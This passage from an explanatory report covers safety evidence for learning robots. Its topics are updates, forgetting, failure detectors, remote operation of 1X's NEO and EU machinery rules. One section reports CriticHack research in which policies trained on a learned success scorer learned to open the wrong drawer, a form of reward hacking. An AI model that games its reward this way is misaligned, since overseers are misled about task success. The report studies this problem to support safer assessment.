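More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows mathematically that doubts about whether the tests are independent can eventually undermine confidence, even when no failure occurs. A very long run without failures could mean that the policy is safe or that the tests were nearly all alike.

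### How much a new version can inherit

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test evidence for a reliability claim must come from the same version of the software that the claim covers, so on a strict reading, no earlier test evidence carries over after an update. Engineers can often trace which functions a change affects in an ordinary program, but they can't explain machine-learned models well enough to do this, so data from earlier versions of those models is probably unusable.

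A less strict approach gives the old evidence some weight. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter and will now drive in summer. They assume that an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, and 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is below 1 in 10,000. They then calculate the lowest confidence the assessor could have, given these beliefs, that the summer rate is below 1 in 1,000.

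In this example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios are worth about 120 clean summer ones. With 200 clean summer scenarios, the winter record raises confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%. Extending the winter record adds less and less, because the assessor is still unsure whether summer is no worse than winter.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, but *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends a similar method to new versions of a vehicle's software. The 120-for-1,000 ratio depends on the assumed beliefs, so the warehouse can't simply apply it to its own picks. It would first need a separate reason to believe that each update doesn't make the policy worse.

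A long record of safe updates does not establish that the next one will be safe. After 52 weeks without a failure, with a new version each week, the fleet would have made 3.64 million picks, enough to support an average failure rate below 1 in 1.2 million across all 52 versions. But that record is also compatible with one version that fails once in 23,000 picks and 51 that never fail, and version 53 could be another bad one.

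### Lost skills and knowledge

Training on new data can erase what a policy learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Zhu, Hong and colleagues measured this on real robot arms in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026). They fine-tuned π0.5 in turn on stacking bowls, hanging up a cup, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box, with 500 demonstrations of each. Separate models, each trained on one job, averaged 86.9 points out of 100, while the model trained on all five in turn averaged 31.4. It scored 85 on pushing the box, the last job it learned, but 20 on stacking bowls and 0 on hanging up the cup.

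Replay, which mixes some old recordings into the new training, raised the average to 97.2. The team kept only 100 old recordings in total and drew one training batch in five from them. When they drew only one batch in twenty from them, the policy still forgot a good deal.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports more encouraging results, though only from simulation. Large pretrained models needed far less replay than small models trained from scratch, and brief fine-tuning restored skills that seemed lost. Without replay, however, success rates on earlier tasks still fell by 56 to 76 percentage points on average.

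Replay protects the skills that appear in the stored recordings. A hundred recordings can't cover every product in a warehouse, so the policy might forget how to handle a rare one. Both studies also measured progress or success on tasks, so a policy that began to grip harder could keep most of its score.

A vision-language model may also lose general knowledge when developers turn it into a robot policy. In *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) tested this by having a simulated arm place a cube on one of two pictures to answer each question. This takes knowledge but little dexterity. They asked 1,720 questions in 12 categories and swapped the pictures' positions to cancel out any preference for one side.

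Six of the seven VLAs chose the right colour 86 to 91% of the time. In most other categories, including emotions, counting and traffic, most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Magma was the main exception, with 80% on traffic. The vision-language models the VLAs were built on scored roughly 20 to 40 points higher in most categories.

That comparison makes the loss look more certain than it is, because the vision-language models answered in text instead of moving an arm. PaliGemma, the model inside π0, also scored about 50% in every category, so these results don't show that π0 lost any knowledge in robot training. Kachaev and colleagues found that the correct answer was often detectable in a VLA's middle layers but less so near its output. A VLA may therefore keep some knowledge that it doesn't use to move the arm.

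Their test of further fine-tuning is closer to a weekly update. After imitation learning on a small set of pick-and-place recordings, OpenVLA's score on colours fell from 89% to 82%. After reinforcement learning, it was 88%. In most other categories, OpenVLA's scores were near chance before the fine-tuning, so they could not fall much.

### A success score that rewards the wrong result

Some developers use a model to judge from camera images whether each attempt succeeded. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots to open the middle one of several drawers, with a model called Robometer judging their attempts. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. When the simulator supplied the true result instead, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

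The team then tested the policies on a real arm, without further training:

| Policy (120 real trials each) | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the true result | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Luo and colleagues explain this with a formula for the ideal result of training that also keeps the policy close to its starting point:

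new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(score/λ),

where a smaller λ gives the score more influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot opens the right drawer 20% of the time, the wrong one 15% and none 65%, and that these outcomes score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the new shares are about 41%, 25% and 33%. Training has replaced many failures to open anything with successes, but it has also replaced some with wrong-drawer openings, even though success scores highest.

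A developer could easily miss this, because most failures are obvious and Robometer scores them correctly. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

*No Free Checker* (2026) proposes scoring each new version with a panel of models that weren't used to train it. This should expose faults that only one scoring model has, but two models may share a fault. Luo and colleagues found the same wrong-drawer problem with a second scoring model, RoboReward-8B. To address it, they edited the images to put objects not named in the instruction back in their original places before Robometer scored the images. On the real arm, this kept wrong-drawer failures to 10.8%.

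A score can also reward speed over care, as the one for π\*0.6 may do. Wang and colleagues' robots received 1 for a successful attempt and 0 otherwise, so a robot that bruised a peach but put it in the right box would still receive 1, unless the people labelling attempts counted the bruise as a failure. This danger is an inference from how the rewards work, and measuring it would require counting damaged items before and after training.

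### Practice, corrections and shared faults

In reinforcement learning, a robot has to try movements that may go badly. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves much of this practice into a learned video model, which predicts what the cameras would show after each movement. One component judges whether the predicted attempt succeeds, and another estimates the risk of unwanted contact. On a real Franka arm, the resulting policy had the highest average rate of safe success across five tasks. This is encouraging evidence for safer practice, but the predictions may be least reliable for new objects, where practice is also most dangerous.

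Practice also complicates the count of clean picks. If the fleet adds random variations to its movements only while learning, the clean picks from that period are evidence of behaviour slightly different from its later behaviour.

Corrections can also pass on an operator's habits, such as squeezing too hard. If one operator with this habit supplies a fifth of the corrections for glass jars, a policy trained by imitation may squeeze too hard in about a fifth of similar situations. This estimate is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

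A faulty update is also more dangerous in a fleet because it affects every robot that runs it. Suppose each robot makes 1,000 picks a day, an update causes a harmful failure in 1 of every 1,000 picks, and staff need a day after the first failure to find the cause and stop the robots. During that day, one robot would cause about one more failure, while ten would cause about ten. The ten robots' picks are also less independent than they seem, because all ten will tend to mishandle the same product in the same way.

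### The cost of not updating

A frozen policy can't forget skills or learn from bad labels, but it keeps every fault it has. If the current version has a known fault that causes one harmful failure a day, spending 30 days proving that a replacement is safe means about 30 more failures. The evidence that an unchanged policy is safe also becomes less relevant as new products arrive.

Updates can remove a large share of failures. With 96 robots, the phone-packing policy in *Learning from Fleet Experience* failed about a twelfth as often as before. Wang and colleagues report that their shared policy reached an average success rate of 95% across eight jobs. These results measure whether the job was completed, and the drawer experiment shows that harmful mistakes can increase even as success rises. These gains are still a strong reason to look for safer ways to update instead of stopping updates.

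### Tests before release

A developer can run a regression test, which puts every new version through the same set of difficult scenes. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides 97 simulated scenarios with risks before, during and after a task, and scores safety separately from success. Such a test can show that a known fault has returned. But even if a version passes all 97 scenarios once, the 3/*n* rule supports only the claim that it fails in less than about 3% of scenes like these.

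A fixed test can also miss weaknesses that appear in scenes it doesn't include. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) used software that learns from earlier results which scenes are likely to cause failures, then selects new ones that are both risky and different. In a simulated test of picking up seven kinds of object, the VLA GR00T-N1.6 succeeded 64.4% of the time in randomly selected scenes and 34.7% of the time in scenes the software selected. The lower figure isn't an estimate of everyday reliability, because the scenes were chosen to cause failures, but it shows how much random selection can miss. A sensible test suite would keep every scene that has ever caused a failure and add new ones found by searching again with each software version.

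Regression tests can make it more credible that the new version is no worse than the old one, but they don't make the old version's clean picks count as the new version's own. Methods like that of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues can then give the old picks some weight as evidence about the new version.

Shadow running can preserve more evidence. The old policy keeps controlling the arm while the new one receives the same images, and software compares the movements they propose. Suppose the old policy has made 300,000 clean picks, and the new one proposes practically the same movements in 98% of cases. The old evidence still applies to those cases if the comparison is strict enough. For the other 2% to add no more than 1 harmful failure per 100,000 picks overall, they must fail harmfully no more than once in 2,000 picks. Showing this takes 6,000 clean picks from that 2%.

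The fleet would take 30 days to encounter 6,000 such cases in normal work, but less than one day if a tester could recreate them. Together, the two parts support a rate below 1 in 50,000, with at least 90% confidence. This is weaker than the original claim but much better than starting again with no evidence.

Shadow running works best for the first steps of a pick, such as choosing the object. The old policy still controls the robot, so once the new one would have moved differently, the cameras no longer show what it would have seen. The comparison therefore can't reveal whether the new policy's grip would have slipped.

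### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the warehouse installs the new version on one robot and leaves the other nine unchanged. If the update causes a harmful failure in 1 of every 1,000 picks, the warehouse has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure within three days. It should expect about three failures in that time, compared with 30 if it had updated all ten robots. But if the rate is 1 in 20,000, the chance of seeing a failure in three days is only 14%. At 1,000 picks a day, one robot would need 300 days to reach 300,000 picks.

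*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar approach for self-driving cars, called confidence bootstrapping. Operators use a new system sparingly at first and expand its use as evidence of safe operation accumulates. The old version's record remains valid for the robots that still run it, but a gradual release does not by itself make that record apply to the new version.

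The log must record which software version was running during each pick. *Learning from Fleet Experience* notes that robots in a learning fleet may run different versions at the same time, so a combined total could hide a bad version. Running the old and new versions on the same days also helps separate the effect of the update from the effect of a change in stock.

If the new version causes trouble, the warehouse can restore the old one. All the evidence that the old version is safe then applies again, as long as the warehouse also restores that version's prompts, settings and any stored demonstrations, and the products haven't changed much. Restoring the old version can't undo harm already done, and the next update may bring the fault back if the bad data stays in the training set. RECAP retrains from the original model, which makes such data easier to remove.

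### Limits outside the policy

A separate controller can limit the arm's speed and force, regardless of what movement the policy commands. If an update can't alter this controller, earlier measurements of the arm's stopping distance and maximum force remain valid for every software version, provided the arm, gripper and permitted loads stay the same. For the hazards the controller covers, more of the old evidence stays valid after an update than if safety depended on tests of the policy.

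The same principle applies to checks on more complicated behaviour. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes a system in which one part proposes an action, a checker can block it and a fallback then takes over. Suppose such a checker blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous movements. The fleet could then meet its target even if the policy requested a dangerous movement once in every 1,000 picks. A run of 3,000 picks without such a request, less than a third of a day's work, would support the claim that the policy stays within that rate.

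However, a retrained policy may make different mistakes, so someone has to show that the checker still blocks 99% of them after an update. A force limit might stop an arm that starts pressing too hard, but not one that starts gently opening the wrong drawer.

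## Household robots that call a remote operator

When one of Amazon's robots can't handle an item, people who work in the building take over. A robot in a home has no trained person nearby, so its maker has to provide an operator who can take over through the internet. The company 1X does this with NEO, a humanoid robot for housework. 1X opened pre-orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month.

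### What NEO does by itself

NEO is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body in a knitted suit. According to The Robot Report, it should be able to open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights from the first day. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* estimates that it probably can't handle any task longer than 30 seconds. smartmania.cz's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that 1X blocks cooking completely at first.

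If NEO can't do a chore, its owner can book a session in "Expert Mode". A 1X employee in the United States then uses a virtual-reality headset to steer the robot through the job. Owners can also steer it themselves with a headset, from anywhere in the world.

The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO at 1X's headquarters in October 2025. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that the robot completed no task on its own. In what appears to be the same trial, smartmania.cz reports that NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person steered all these movements, so the slow times reflect the robot's body, cameras and remote controls rather than its AI model, and a better model alone may not make NEO quick.

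### What the operator sees

The operator sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head, at about the eye height of an adult, and hears it through the robot's microphones. The owner must schedule the session and then admit the operator by voice or phone. Light rings on the sides of NEO's head change colour while the operator is connected. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, and owners can mark rooms that NEO may not enter.

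These protections have gaps. As smartmania.cz points out, blurring faces doesn't hide the letters on the table, and an owner who bars NEO from the bathroom has to clean it without the robot. Also, only the owner gives consent, and a guest may not know what the coloured lights mean.

Each session also produces training data for NEO's AI model. Bernt Børnich, the founder and head of 1X, describes this as a kind of social contract, in which people who buy NEO in 2026 expect to share data from their homes because the company can't improve the robot without it. Sharing is optional, and 1X promises that NEO works without it. But opting out can only limit what the company keeps and uses, because the operator still needs a live view of the home to steer the robot.

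### NEO in late 2026

1X has started full production at a factory in Hayward, California, and plans to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. The company's goal for the first year is 10,000 robots, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. Customers outside the United States will have to wait until at least 2027.

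No independent test in a customer's home appears to have been published by November 2026, so the 2025 press trial remains the main outside evidence. The hardware has improved since then. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) describes new hands that sense touch and control their force, but says NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

1X is more optimistic and claims in a press release that NEO is starting to learn on its own. Børnich has said that the robot will do most tasks autonomously in 2026, though not very well at first. In October 2026 the Russian magazine Computerra, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры*, still described NEO as a robot controlled by an operator in a headset.

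### Detecting a failure from inside the policy

As 1X describes Expert Mode, the owner decides when NEO needs help. This works when the owner knows a chore is too hard, but if a chore goes wrong while the owner is out, the robot would have to detect the problem and call someone itself. Researchers have built several detectors that could trigger such a call, but 1X doesn't appear to have said whether NEO uses one.

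*SAFE* (2025) presents a detector that reads the internal results of a VLA just before the model turns them into movements. A small network *g* converts these results, a list of numbers *e*, into a warning at each moment, and the software adds the warnings up:

*s*ₜ = σ(*g*(*e*₁)) + … + σ(*g*(*e*ₜ)),

where σ squeezes each warning into the range from 0 to 1. The developers train *g* on successful and failed attempts, so that *s* stays low in the successes and rises in the failures. They only have to label whole attempts, not the moment when something went wrong. The detector takes less than a millisecond to run.

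Failure detection can work on new tasks because a policy's internal activations sometimes look alike whenever it fails. When one vision-language-action model (VLA) failed at simulated household tasks, for example after the arm had dropped a pot, its activations ended up in the same region whatever the task.

Such detectors are usually judged by the chance that a randomly chosen failed attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50%. In simulation, the detector reached 81% on tasks it had trained on and 78% on new ones. On a real arm with 13 tasks, such as putting a marker in a cup, it reached 87% on trained tasks but only 64% on new ones. According to the paper, this may be because the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

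Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, avoid the need for failed attempts. Their system, FAIL-Detect, learns what successful attempts look like and treats anything very different as a sign of trouble. Its best version uses flow matching in the opposite direction from π0.7. A network *f* learns to turn each observation *O* from the demonstrations into random noise, and the score is the squared length of its result:

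*Z* = *O* + *f*(*O*), score = ‖*Z*‖².

The network converts a familiar observation into a *Z* that resembles ordinary noise, but an unfamiliar one tends to give a much longer *Z*, because the network has never learned to convert anything like it.

Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. It averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on two real jobs, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use whichever of several scores worked best in each setting, and a developer couldn't know in advance which one that would be.

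The detectors vary widely in how much warning they give. In one set of simulated tasks, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after the first step, before the arm could have made a visible mistake, so its score must have reflected the starting scene or the task itself. But FAIL-Detect's alarm often came just as a part slipped from the gripper, and in SAFE's examples from the real arm, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out. An alarm that late can bring someone to clean up a broken glass, but it can't prevent the drop.

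### Where to set the alarm

A detector needs a threshold above which it raises the alarm. Both systems set it with conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits false alarms without any assumption about how the scores are distributed. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. The robot completes the job successfully 99 times, and the software records the highest score in each run.
2. The software ranks the 99 scores from lowest to highest.
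3. It sets the threshold at the 95th score and raises the alarm whenever a new run exceeds it.

For *n* runs and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95.

Suppose the robot completes a hundredth successful run under the same conditions as the other 99. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The run triggers a false alarm only if its score ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

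SAFE and FAIL-Detect vary the threshold during an attempt because the scores of successful runs also vary. They compare each run's score with the average score of successful runs at the same moment and rank the largest differences.

The 5% limit on false alarms holds on average over all the sets of 99 runs the developer might have collected. With one particular set, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 10%. The method also needs at least 19 runs to support a limit of 5%. In one of the towel tests, Xu and colleagues had only 13 runs for setting the threshold, so even a threshold at the highest score only limits false alarms to 1 in 14, or about 7%.

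### Unfamiliar objects, missed failures and updates

The argument for the 5% limit depends on the new run being like the old ones. An unfamiliar object breaks this condition, because it can raise the score even when the robot handles it well. Suppose a robot's false-alarm rate is 5% on successful jobs with familiar objects and 40% on successful jobs with new ones. If 20% of its successful jobs involve new objects, the overall rate is 12%.

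Xu and colleagues tested a failure detector on real robots after crumpling the towel and putting a blue spatula beside it, or replacing the white cleaning towel with a green one. With thresholds set on the familiar scenes, most versions of the detector got worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run as a failure. Thresholds set on successful runs in the changed scenes worked better, but a household robot can't practise with every new towel first. The researchers suggest that some of these alarms may have been reasonable, because the robot often succeeded slowly and with jerky movements.

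SAFE had the same problem with new tasks. In three of five sets of tests, it raised more false alarms than the chosen limit allowed.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tries to prepare SAFE for such changes by adding clutter, new objects and reworded instructions to the runs that train the detector and set its threshold. The F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are genuine. On a real arm, it rose from 0.41 to 0.54 with π0 and from 0.75 to 0.81 with a related model, π0-FAST.

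An alarm that went off on every attempt would have had an F1 score of 0.73 with π0 and 0.77 with π0-FAST, because more than half of the attempts failed. With π0, even the improved detector scored below this useless alarm. F1 is a poor measure here because it does not count the successful runs in which a detector correctly stays silent, but the comparison shows that the method still needs much improvement on real robots.

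The threshold is calculated only from successful runs, so it also doesn't limit missed failures. An alarm that went off at random in 5% of runs would meet the same limit on false alarms but miss 95% of failures. If a detector's actual false-alarm rate were 5%, a balanced accuracy of 74% would mean that it caught 53% of failures.

Updating the policy requires a new threshold and usually a new detector, because SAFE reads the policy's internal results and retraining can change what they mean. *SAFE* used separate detectors for two versions of one policy that were trained for different robots, because their internal results differed. Training the detector takes less than a minute, but 99 successful runs of a five-minute job take more than eight hours. If each of 50 chores needed its own threshold, one update would require over 400 hours of successful runs, and SAFE would also need failed runs.

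Two later methods reduce other requirements. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no examples of failed attempts. It checks whether the policy's internal results are unusual and whether each new series of movements agrees with the one before. *FailureSpot* (2026) estimates when an attempt starts to fail, using the exact times when failure began for only 15% of the recordings from its training tasks. Both methods still depend on data from a particular policy, so they need recalibrating after that policy is updated.

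### Asking before the robot moves

An earlier system, KnowNo, used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a question before acting. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. The software keeps every option above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. If the plastic bowl and the metal bowl both remain, the robot asks which one the person means.

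The threshold comes from examples in which people have marked the correct step. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and made the threshold stricter, so that the limit would hold for 99% of the sets of examples they might have collected. In kitchen tests with a real robot, they aimed for a correct plan at least 85% of the time and reached 87%, compared with 62% without help, but the robot asked for help in 67% of trials. With a weaker language model, the system also reached the target in a test without the robot, but it had to ask for help 86% of the time.

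The robot completed the whole task in only 76% of the kitchen trials, because the guarantee covers the choice of a step but not the movement. The guarantee also assumes that the model has a correct description of the objects and that the person answers correctly. A later method, *LBAP* (2024), adds a check of whether each step is feasible. KnowNo and SAFE cover different mistakes. Unlike SAFE, KnowNo can ask which bowl to use, but it won't detect that the bowl is slipping, which SAFE may do.

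### The person who answers the call

A glass that falls from a 90-centimetre counter hits the floor in 0.43 seconds. Even an operator who is already watching will usually be too late, because the video has to reach them, they have to react, and their command has to travel back. An operator who has to put on a headset and work out what is happening may need half a minute. Remote help is therefore useful when a robot is stuck, but the robot itself has to respond to fast failures, for example by tightening its grip or stopping automatically.

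Stopping to wait for an operator isn't always safe. A robot that freezes while holding a pan over a flame makes the situation worse, and a humanoid has to keep its balance while it waits. SlashGear mentions a Tesla robot that collapsed on camera after its operator apparently disconnected.

The operator also needs to know what went wrong. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests a detector that names the type of failure as well. On a real robot, the version that did best in unfamiliar conditions named the type correctly 54% of the time in familiar conditions but only 22% in unfamiliar ones, where random guessing would give 20%. An operator would do better to look at the scene than to rely on the label.

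The operator's attention becomes a problem as the robot improves. The table assumes a detector that catches 53% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful jobs.

| Per 1,000 jobs | Robot fails 20% of jobs | Robot fails 2% of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 106 | 11 |
| Failures missed | 94 | 9 |
| False alarms | 40 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are genuine | 73% | 18% |

With the better robot, four out of five alarms would be false, so an operator might start to dismiss alarms too quickly. The detector would have to improve along with the policy to prevent this.

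The number of robots per operator also matters. Suppose each robot needs help 10% of the time, at independent moments. With five robots per operator, when one robot calls for help, there is about a 34% chance that at least one of the other four also needs it (1 − 0.9⁴). With ten robots, the chance is 61%. Real calls are likely to cluster, because many households want the same chores done in the evening and a faulty update affects every robot at once.

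### A route to autonomy, or a substitute for it

Børnich defends remote operation by arguing that NEO can only become autonomous with large amounts of data from real homes. Every home contains different objects in different places, and people keep moving them, so factory recordings can't replace this data. Remote operation lets the robot do useful work in the meantime, and the operator's movements can serve as demonstrations or corrections, much as in π\*0.6's training. In its investment-research page *1X Teleoperated Home Robot Service*, Sacra expects operators to move from doing whole chores to handling only unusual cases.

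1X also has a strong financial reason to reduce how much remote help its robots need. If 10,000 robots each needed one hour of help a day, 1X would need 1,250 operators working eight-hour shifts every day. A $499 monthly subscription would bring in about $17 for each hour of help, before subtracting the cost of the robot.

Remote operation makes it hard to tell how much a robot can do on its own, because a clean kitchen looks the same whether the AI model or an employee cleaned it. When Tesla showed its Optimus robots serving drinks in October 2024, people were controlling part of their work remotely, and Elon Musk didn't mention this on stage. 1X is more open and advertises the operator as a feature, but it doesn't appear to have published how often its NEO robot needs one.

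A falling number of remote sessions wouldn't settle the question, because owners might have stopped booking difficult chores. 1X could give better evidence by testing NEO on a fixed list of chores in unfamiliar homes after each update, and publishing the share it finishes alone and the minutes of help it needs for the rest.

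## European rules for machines that change after sale

Before selling a robot in the European Union, a company must show that the robot meets EU safety requirements and then attach the CE marking. From 20 January 2027, the requirements for most machines will come from the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. It replaces a 2006 directive that has no rules on machine learning.

Industry associations have tried to delay parts of the regulation. CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) warns that companies and authorities may interpret some requirements differently because these have to match other new laws. According to IBF Solutions, which advises machine builders, the associations wanted several provisions, including the duty to log software versions, postponed to 11 December 2027. The EU amended the regulation in July 2026 without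 granting this delay. A Northern Ireland Assembly paper on the amendment still gives 20 January 2027 as the starting date.

### When an outside body must check the robot

The law treats a learned component that protects people very differently from one that only carries out the robot's task. Suppose an arm sorts products beside an aisle where people walk. A learned policy chooses the arm's movements, and a conventional laser scanner stops the arm when someone comes close. The scanner performs the safety function, which the regulation defines as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. If the maker replaces the scanner with a neural network that detects people in camera images, the network performs the safety function instead.

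The European Union requires an outside assessment of a safety function that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The maker must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products. It can do so in one of three ways:

- The notified body examines the design, and the maker ensures that every robot matches it.
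- The notified body approves and monitors the maker's quality system.
- The notified body checks each robot individually.

The outside assessment covers only the learned safety system. If the arm uses a laser scanner for safety instead, the robot maker assesses the whole arm itself, even if it retrains the picking policy every night.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, it covers only systems whose behaviour changes after sale. This fits the ordinary meaning of the words, and other provisions mention a "learning phase". On a wider reading, it covers any system that learned its behaviour from data, even if the model is now frozen. The grounds for requiring an outside assessment include a lack of suitable standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, and both can apply to a frozen model.

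Even on the narrow reading, a company that sells a frozen person detector as a separate product will probably need a notified body. Devices that detect people are on a second list, and their makers may do the assessment without one only if they follow official European standards that cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, reports that no such standards for AI in machinery are available yet.

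A robot maker that builds its own frozen detector into an arm might avoid both lists, because only the first expressly includes systems embedded in a machine. The same network would then need an outside assessment if sold separately but not if sold inside a robot, even though a person it failed to detect would be in just as much danger either way. Authorities may well reject this reading.

### Limits on what a robot may learn

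Every robot the regulation covers must meet the essential safety requirements, whoever assesses it. Before the sale, the maker must consider the hazards it can foresee from the way the robot's behaviour is meant to develop. For example, if a robot can learn to move faster, the maker must assess the highest speed it could reach, not just its speed when sold.

The control system of a robot with self-evolving behaviour must also:

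- keep the robot within its defined task and movement space;
- prevent the robot or its operators from changing settings or rules, including during learning, if the change could create a hazard;
- allow people to correct the robot at any time so that it stays safe.

A separate controller that learning can't alter can keep a robot within its movement space. Keeping it to a "defined task" is harder. A maker can define the sorting arm's task as moving boxed products from one belt to another, but a definition broad enough to cover all of π0.7's tasks would rule out very little.

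Read literally, the ban on hazardous changes would prevent most learning, because almost any change to a robot's policy could cause harm in some situation. A more workable reading is that the maker must contain the effects of learning but need not prove that every possible new policy is harmless. The regulation leaves some room for this, since when the state of the art doesn't allow a maker to meet a requirement fully, the maker must come as close as possible.

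The general requirements also oblige makers to pay particular attention to preventing a machine from dropping or ejecting what it holds. Amazon's stowing robots drop items, which would probably be acceptable only if barriers or distance keep falling items from hurting anyone. If a robot has a remote operator, a lost connection must not create a hazard, and the maker should avoid making the operator concentrate for long periods while monitoring it.

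### Which records the maker must keep

| Record | Which robots | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions, and versions of safety software installed after sale | All | Five years after installation |
| Data on the decisions of a software-based safety system | Those with self-evolving behaviour | One year after collection |
| Technical documentation, which may include source code | All | At least ten years after sale |

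The robot must also identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration.

These duties centre on the safety system. If the scanner works correctly but the policy makes the robot drop a jug on someone's foot, the regulation doesn't clearly require anyone to have kept the camera images or the instruction that led to the movement. It is also unclear whether adding a demonstration to GEN-1.5's context window changes the robot's "configuration".

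The first two kinds of record are kept only to prove to a national authority, on request, that the robot complies. An injured worker has no direct right to them under these provisions.

### When a later change creates a new manufacturer

A company that changes a robot it has bought may become legally responsible as the robot's manufacturer. This happens if it makes a "substantial modification", which has four conditions:

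1. Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after its sale or first use.
2. The manufacturer didn't foresee or plan the change.
3. The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. The risk makes it necessary either to add guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or to take extra measures for the machine's stability or strength.

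The company must then assess the affected machine and declare that it complies. Private users who modify their robots for their own use are exempt.

A factory might fine-tune a box-packing arm to handle kitchen knives, a use the maker never planned. If the factory then has to connect a light curtain to the arm's safety controller, the factory becomes the manufacturer. It probably doesn't if a fixed fence without an interlock is enough, because the fence requires no change to the control system.

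The fourth condition suits hardware better than learned behaviour. When a new policy is dangerous, the right response is often to restore the old one rather than add a guard. It is then unclear whether the condition applies, even if the new policy has greatly increased the risk.

The threshold is lower for importers and distributors. They count as manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance, so a dealer that fine-tunes robots before delivery should be especially careful.

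### The rules applied to three robots

The table compares three versions of the sorting arm, all sold to a warehouse after January 2027.

| Robot | Learned work policy, conventional safety function | Learned safety function |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | The maker assesses the robot before sale | A notified body must assess the safety system before sale if "self-evolving" includes frozen models. Otherwise, this depends on whether the maker sells the system separately |
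| Retrained monthly by its maker | The maker assesses the robot and the planned updates before sale, then checks that each update stays within that assessment | A notified body probably has to assess the safety system before sale, and again when an update may affect compliance |
| Adapts at the customer's site | Before sale, the maker assesses the robot and the limits on what it can learn | A notified body must assess the safety system before sale, and the system must prevent hazardous changes |

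If the arm's model is frozen, the warehouse doesn't need a new conformity assessment as long as it uses the arm as the maker intended. This also applies to new products if the intended use includes them. An arm intended for "boxed products up to two kilograms" would be outside its intended use if it picked up aerosol cans.

When a maker retrains a robot arm every month, it plans the updates, so on a literal reading of the regulation even a bad update isn't a substantial modification. The maker must still correct or recall robots that it has reason to believe don't comply, and warn the authorities if the robots endanger people. But the regulation doesn't specify how many trials a new control policy must pass before it reaches the robots.

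It is also unclear how detailed the plan has to be. A maker might specify which parts of the policy it will change, which tests a new version must pass and which limits stay fixed, or it might say only that a new version will come out every month. If that were enough, one sentence in the manual would keep every update from counting as a substantial modification.

A learned safety function that changes only when an engineer installs a new version is arguably not "self-evolving". If the term does apply and the maker chooses a design examination, it normally has to report later changes that may affect compliance and obtain further approval, which could mean twelve approvals a year with monthly retraining. Approval of the quality system seems to fit monthly retraining better, because the notified body examines how the maker trains, tests and releases new versions.

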